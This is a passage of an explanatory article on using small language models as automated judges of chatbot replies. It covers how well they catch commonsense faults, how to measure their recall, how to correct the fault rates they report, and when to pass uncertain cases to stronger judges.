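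Training that small model took only about three hours on one graphics card, but the combination also needs a larger model. In the DRE experiments, Llama 3.3 70B took about a minute per reply, and the commercial models require sending the conversation to another company. A developer who chose a small judge for speed or privacy would lose those advantages unless only uncertain cases went to the larger model.

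The correlations also don't show whether either method catches commonsense faults, because the human scores are averages of four ratings: how natural, coherent and engaging a reply was, and how well it fitted the facts in the context. The DRE paper gives one relevant example, in which someone who is asked about a weekend in Paris replies by praising the Great Wall. On a five-point scale, the large model alone gave the reply 4.3 and DRE gave it 1.2. A single chosen example can't show how often DRE makes such a correction.

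### Can commonsense make a judge worse?

Zhao and colleagues, who introduced SLIDE, suspect that biases in large models' commonsense reasoning make those models worse judges in specialised domains. If so, a small model trained for the domain might do better, even with weaker commonsense, because it relies less on everyday assumptions.

Training a small judge on conversations from a specialised field could teach it exceptions to everyday beliefs. Suppose a person with diabetes says they feel shaky from low blood sugar, and a chatbot suggests drinking juice. A judge that applied the everyday belief that people with diabetes should avoid sugar would mark down this good advice. A small model trained on conversations about diabetes might have learned the exception. Large models probably know it already, but they could still get less familiar specialised facts wrong.

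GPT-4 rejected about a fifth of the good replies in DailyDialog++, perhaps because it counted too narrow a range of replies as normal. In one example from the paper, one speaker explains when the Dragon Boat Festival takes place, and the other replies that they hadn't heard about that. People gave the reply 4.7 out of 5, the small model gave it 4.6, and a GPT-4 judge gave it only 2.25.

But the experiments don't test the claim, because all three collections consist of general conversation, not specialised dialogue, and the researchers did not measure commonsense bias. The small model had also trained on thousands of labelled DailyDialog++ replies, which could explain its advantage over GPT-4 there. In a later experiment in the DRE paper, the researchers trained the small model only on DailyDialog++, and the combined method still helped on the other two collections.

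A proper test would use specialised dialogues in which an everyday assumption leads to the wrong verdict, and others from the same field in which it leads to the right one. If the claim is correct, large judges should do worse than the small trained model mainly on the first group. The DRE paper attributes large models' poor verdicts to hallucination (made-up information) and a lack of task-specific knowledge, and doesn't repeat the claim about commonsense.

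## When is it reasonable to rely on a small judge?

Relying on a small judge is reasonable when the fault is visible in the wording, such as repetition or an abrupt change of subject. When a small judge flags a physical or social commonsense fault, the flag deserves attention, but a missing flag is only weak evidence that the reply is free of such faults. A developer who needs more reliable results has to test the judge on the fault in question, then either correct the rates it reports or pass its doubtful cases to a stronger judge, though commonsense faults can undermine both remedies.

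### Sorting uses by what the verdict depends on

Format is the easiest case and often needs no judge, because a short program can check a word limit, a banned phrase or a missing field more reliably than a language model. A program can also find exact repetition, so the judge is needed only for repetition in different words. The 8B Llama judge at DSTC12 agreed with students more on repetition than on any other quality, but the correlation was only 0.39.

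Relevance is harder to judge, and the same Llama judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.23 with students' ratings. Small judges can do much better after training. The 66-million-parameter model in SLIDE rejected 90% of replies that shared words with the conversation but didn't fit it. A small judge trained on similar conversations is therefore a reasonable way to find off-topic replies.

A reply can be relevant and still make no sense. Mikhailov and colleagues ask judges about relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. B's offer to ask Dana about the cake could pass the first four.

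No test so far shows a small judge catching most faults in physical or social commonsense, and even large judges miss many of them. Small models answer physical questions better than social ones, so a small judge may be somewhat safer to rely on for physical faults. But models often fail to use what they know when they judge. It is still reasonable to use a small judge to find some bad replies with little compute, as long as nobody treats the remaining replies as checked.

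### Size, guidance and consistency

In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (March 2026), Biskupski and Kleber started with 37 models and dropped the weaker ones in stages. Seven, most with 1.5B parameters or fewer, could not reliably return a verdict in the requested format. The rest answered yes-or-no questions about other models' answers, such as whether an answer encouraged harm or revealed personal information. Of the open models with 13B parameters or fewer, only Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral NeMo 12B reached the final round, even though models up to 9B had to meet a lower standard.

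Most of the open models that agreed closely with people had 32B parameters or more. Qwen2.5 14B, just over the usual cutoff for a small model, was an exception. It also made good use of extra guidance in the prompt, such as worked steps for reaching a verdict, while most smaller models did as well or better with simpler instructions. Adding "check whether the reply gives away a secret" to a small judge's prompt may therefore not help.

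Asking a model to review its own verdict usually made the verdict worse, especially for Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Choosing a model that reasons before answering may work better than elaborate prompting. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports an average score of 84.5 on a multilingual test for a judge that reasoned and 75.6 for one that did not, but it also warns against using very small judges.

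Biskupski and Kleber used only 534 items, each a single exchange labeled by one person, and none of the items tested commonsense. Their results are a reason to be cautious about small judges in general, but they can't show how a particular one would handle dialogue.

Consistency is not a good reason to trust a judge either, because a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent but useless. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on three benchmarks. Qwen3 8B was the only one with a published size under 13B. It was the most consistent of the 16 judges they ran repeatedly, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but it also had the strongest position bias of all 21. Its share of verdicts for the first answer was 19 percentage points from an even split.

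Nandakishore (2026), in *CLM-as-a-Judge*, found that the same Qwen model changed 22% of its verdicts when the answers appeared in a different order. Running a judge twice on identical input wouldn't reveal this.

A judge's rank can also change from one benchmark to the next. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, where the labels are people's preferences, and 20th on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can identify the correct answer. One reason is that the judges' MT-Bench scores were so close together that small differences changed the order. Qwen3 8B was near the bottom on all three benchmarks, in 18th, 19th and last place, so none of them would have made it look like a good choice.

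Norman and colleagues recommend a minimum set of checks before using a judge: correcting its agreement for chance, swapping the order of the answers, repeating each run at least three times, and using at least two different kinds of benchmark. These checks would reveal flaws in a judge like Qwen3 8B, but none of them measures recall on a particular fault.

### Testing the judge on the fault that matters

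To measure recall on commonsense errors, a developer needs replies that people have confirmed to be faulty in that way. With n faulty replies and a recall of r, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

The margin is widest when r is 50%, and keeping it to 10 percentage points then requires 96 faulty replies. If 12% of replies have a commonsense fault, people would have to read about 800 randomly chosen replies to find 96. If only 5% do, as may be the case with newer chatbots, they would have to read about 1,900.

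Constructed pairs take less work. A writer changes only the detail that makes a reply sensible, as in the matched replies about Dana and Marc. Getting 96 faulty replies this way takes 192 replies in all instead of 800 or more, and the writer knows which ones are faulty.

Some of the work of building a test for a judge can be automated. KC used artificially damaged answers and needed only 200 verdicts to test a judge in each language on an ordinary computer. But a judge can spot damage such as shuffled sentences from the wording alone, so this kind of test doesn't measure commonsense.

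Constructed pairs can't show how often the fault occurs in real replies, and they include only faults that the writer thought of. Real faults may also be less obvious, or may come with other faults that make the judge more likely to reject the reply, so recall on constructed pairs is only a rough guide to recall on real replies.

The pairs also need variety. Eight versions of the surprise party mostly test the same inference, so a judge that fails one will probably fail others. If 96 pairs cover only 12 situations with eight versions each, and verdicts on the same situation have a correlation of 0.5, the pairs count as only about 21 independent ones under the formula used earlier for repeated votes. The margin of error would then be about 21 points instead of 10.

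It is practical to test a judge on constructed pairs first, because a developer can reject one that fails most of them without paying anyone to read hundreds of real replies. If the judge passes, the larger sample is worth the cost. The test should use the same format as the real task, because a judge that can choose the better of two replies may still approve the faulty one when given that reply alone.

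### Correcting the rate a judge reports

A judge with known error rates can give a useful estimate of how often a chatbot fails, even if many of its individual verdicts are wrong. Its observed rate mixes real faults with false alarms, and rearranging the earlier formula separates them:

true rate = (observed rate − f)/(r − f)

If a judge with a recall of 40% and a false alarm rate of 5% flags 10% of replies, the estimated true rate of bad replies is (0.10 − 0.05)/(0.40 − 0.05), or 14.3%. This method goes back to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Lee and colleagues show how to calculate a confidence interval for the estimate, and how to narrow it by choosing how to divide human labels between good and bad answers.

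*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that the correction has no solution if r equals f, because the judge then flags faulty and sound replies equally often. Fiedler adds that the correction becomes unstable when r and f are close, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error. The correction can also give impossible answers. If the judge in the example flagged only 3% of replies, the estimated true rate would be −5.7%.

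According to *Catching One in Five*, if a judge has a recall of about 20% and reports a defect rate of 10%, the true rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on the judge's exact recall and false alarm rate. The paper gives this range only as an illustration. When the judge reported no defects, correcting for its recall and false alarm rate could not recover the ones it had missed.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) shows that when faults are rare, a small error in f changes the estimate more than a small error in r does. In the example, an error of one percentage point in f changes the estimate by about 2.5 points, while the same error in r changes it by about 0.4. The true rate is 6.3% if f is really 8%, and 21.1% if f is 2%.

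Shen's method estimates the fault rate, r, and f together from a few human labels and many judge verdicts. It restricts r and f to ranges that the human labels support, which prevents a small sample from producing extreme estimates. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with existing methods. Grouping items by the judge's confidence and estimating separate error rates for each group reduced it by up to about 30%.

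If the ranges for r and f are wrong, however, more verdicts from the judge won't remove the error. Grouping verdicts by confidence also helps only if the judge's confidence is related to its mistakes. If the judge approves B's offer to ask Dana as confidently as it approves a sound reply, both will fall in the same group. Shen and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments and unsafe answers, with judges of 8B and 70B parameters, but not on commonsense.

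A correction may also save less work than it seems to. People who label 800 random replies to measure a judge's recall have already measured the chatbot's fault rate, to within about 2.3 points if the rate is 12%. The correction is useful mainly for later batches or other chatbots, and only if r and f stay the same. Fiedler found that they can differ greatly between the models being judged. Using recall from constructed pairs carries a similar risk. If recall were 60% on those pairs but 40% on the chatbot's replies, the estimate in the example would be 9.1% instead of 14.3%.

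### Adjusting scores on open-ended tasks

Other methods adjust a judge's scores to better match people's preferences. In *SLMEval*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) tested several on messages from a to-do list app. One, G-Eval, has GPT-4 reason through each score. Its ranking of the chatbots correlated with people's ranking at 0.41 for daily pep talks but −0.55 for recommendations. A version that also used the probabilities of the possible scores did no better, at 0.19 and −0.53.

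SLMEval instead uses a compressed Llama 3.1 model that runs on a laptop, and gives each chatbot a weight based on a small number of human comparisons. The judge scores two chatbots' replies from 1 to 10, and SLMEval multiplies each score by the chatbot's weight. Suppose there are only two chatbots, and people prefer A to B three times out of four. Their weights are then 0.75 and 0.25. If the judge scores A's reply 6 and B's reply 8, the weighted scores are 4.5 and 2, so A wins.

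The correlations rose to 0.48 and 0.57. But the study ranked only about 11 chatbots, so even 0.57 could be due to chance, and the weights contain people's opinions of the chatbots. The method might correctly rank a chatbot that often spoils surprises, but it would not help the judge find the replies that spoil them, so it is no use for filtering training data, which needs a verdict on each reply.

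### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger judge

Another option is to accept a cheap judge's verdict when its confidence is high and send the case to a stronger judge otherwise. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JEV-as-a-Judge*. JEV is a commercial judge that, like PayPal's, returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Its developer has not published its size, so the results don't show what a small judge can do.

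The researchers treated the largest probability as JEV's confidence and sent a pair of answers to GPT-6 when that confidence was below 0.9. They had chosen this threshold using 96 other pairs. Of 1,610 new pairs, 31.5% went to GPT-6, including 85% of those that JEV had got wrong. The combination was right 93.4% of the time and cost 41% as much as GPT-6 alone, which was right 92.5% of the time.

The savings depended on the task. The combination sent 25% of pairs to GPT-6 on ordinary preferences from RewardBench, but 65% on the harder JudgeBench. In a later live test on two new sets of difficult questions, it matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%, but sent 74% of pairs to GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the cost.

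JEV did nearly as well as GPT-6 when the verdict was evident from the text, but trailed by 7 to 28 points when it had to reason its way to an answer, as in mathematics or logic. A judge has to infer that B's question would tell Dana about the party. If that kind of inference is more like the logic questions than the ordinary preference questions, a judge like JEV would need to pass many such cases to a stronger judge.

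Li and colleagues recommend setting the threshold with about 100 labelled examples from the task. The developer tries each threshold on these examples and keeps the cheapest one for which even a pessimistic estimate of the accuracy loss is at most two percentage points. In simulations, the loss exceeded this limit about 5% of the time under this rule, compared with 40 to 50% of the time when the threshold was chosen using the average estimate. But a judge can stay within a limit on overall accuracy loss and still miss many faults of a rare kind. If 5% of replies have a commonsense fault, a two-point loss could come from missing two fifths of those faults.

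Results are less encouraging for models known to be small. Nandakishore tried the same approach with CLM, an 8B model, and Qwen3-32B as the stronger judge. CLM's verdicts were close to guessing on the harder tests, and its average confidence was up to 40 points higher than its accuracy. A simple adjustment brought its confidence in line with its accuracy. But few verdicts were then confident enough to keep, so 92 to 100% of cases went to the larger model, which was safe but saved almost nothing.

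Cygnet, a judge built on the 12B version of Gemma 4, may be a better candidate. In Li's tests, it was right 83.7% of the time on three public benchmarks, compared with 88.3% for JEV, and its confidence distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones nearly as well as JEV's did. The tests did not combine it with a stronger judge.

*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) compared cheap and expensive commercial models at grading schoolwork. The cheap Claude model passed only 7% of cases to the expensive one, and the pair came close to the expensive model's accuracy. The Gemini pair cut costs by 81% but remained less accurate, because the cheap model's confidence predicted its errors poorly. A developer therefore has to check how well a particular model's confidence predicts its errors, as well as how accurate it is.

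### Confident mistakes

A judge that fails to infer that Dana will find out has no basis for lowering its confidence. It may give B's reply full marks with high confidence, and the reply then won't go to the stronger judge.

JEV shows that this can happen with other kinds of mistake. When the worse answer had the more elaborate style, 7.9% of JEV's confident verdicts were wrong, compared with 1.5% when the better answer had it. On free-text answers judged without a reference, JEV was right only 53.5% of the time, but its confidence averaged 0.91. Its confidence was no higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 did about as badly on those answers, which resemble ordinary chat replies more than the exam questions do.

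Skywork, an 8B model, made many confident mistakes on JudgeBench. When it served as the cheap judge, it decided the 91 of 270 pairs on which its confidence was high and sent the rest to GPT-6. The combination got 18 fewer pairs right than GPT-6 alone, and the entire loss came from those 91 pairs.

Nobody appears to have measured how often small judges are confidently wrong about commonsense in dialogue, but the constructed replies described above would make it easy to test. Let a be the share of faulty replies that the small judge confidently flags, s the share it passes on, and b the stronger judge's recall on those. The combined recall is then

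a + s × b

Suppose the small judge confidently flags 25% of faulty replies, sends 20% to a stronger judge and confidently approves the other 55%. If the stronger judge catches 70% of the faulty replies it receives, the combined recall is 39%. Even a perfect stronger judge would raise recall only to 45%. The share of faulty replies that the small judge confidently approves therefore matters more than its average confidence or accuracy.

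The stronger judge may also make the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared JEV with three language models on 5,003 judgements, including ratings of dialogue replies. The three models came from their makers' lower-priced ranges but still cost far more to run than JEV. When JEV was confidently wrong, the other models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Some of this agreement may come from the models using a rating scale differently from people rather than from a shared gap in knowledge. Passing cases on to another judge improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with the best possible thresholds.

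Passing on more of the small judge's cases would catch more of its mistakes but cost more. A developer could also pass on every dialogue that involves a secret, a plan or a promise, however confident the judge is. In either case, people should read a random sample of the replies the judge confidently approved. If they find no commonsense faults in 300 replies, the true rate among such replies is probably below 1%.
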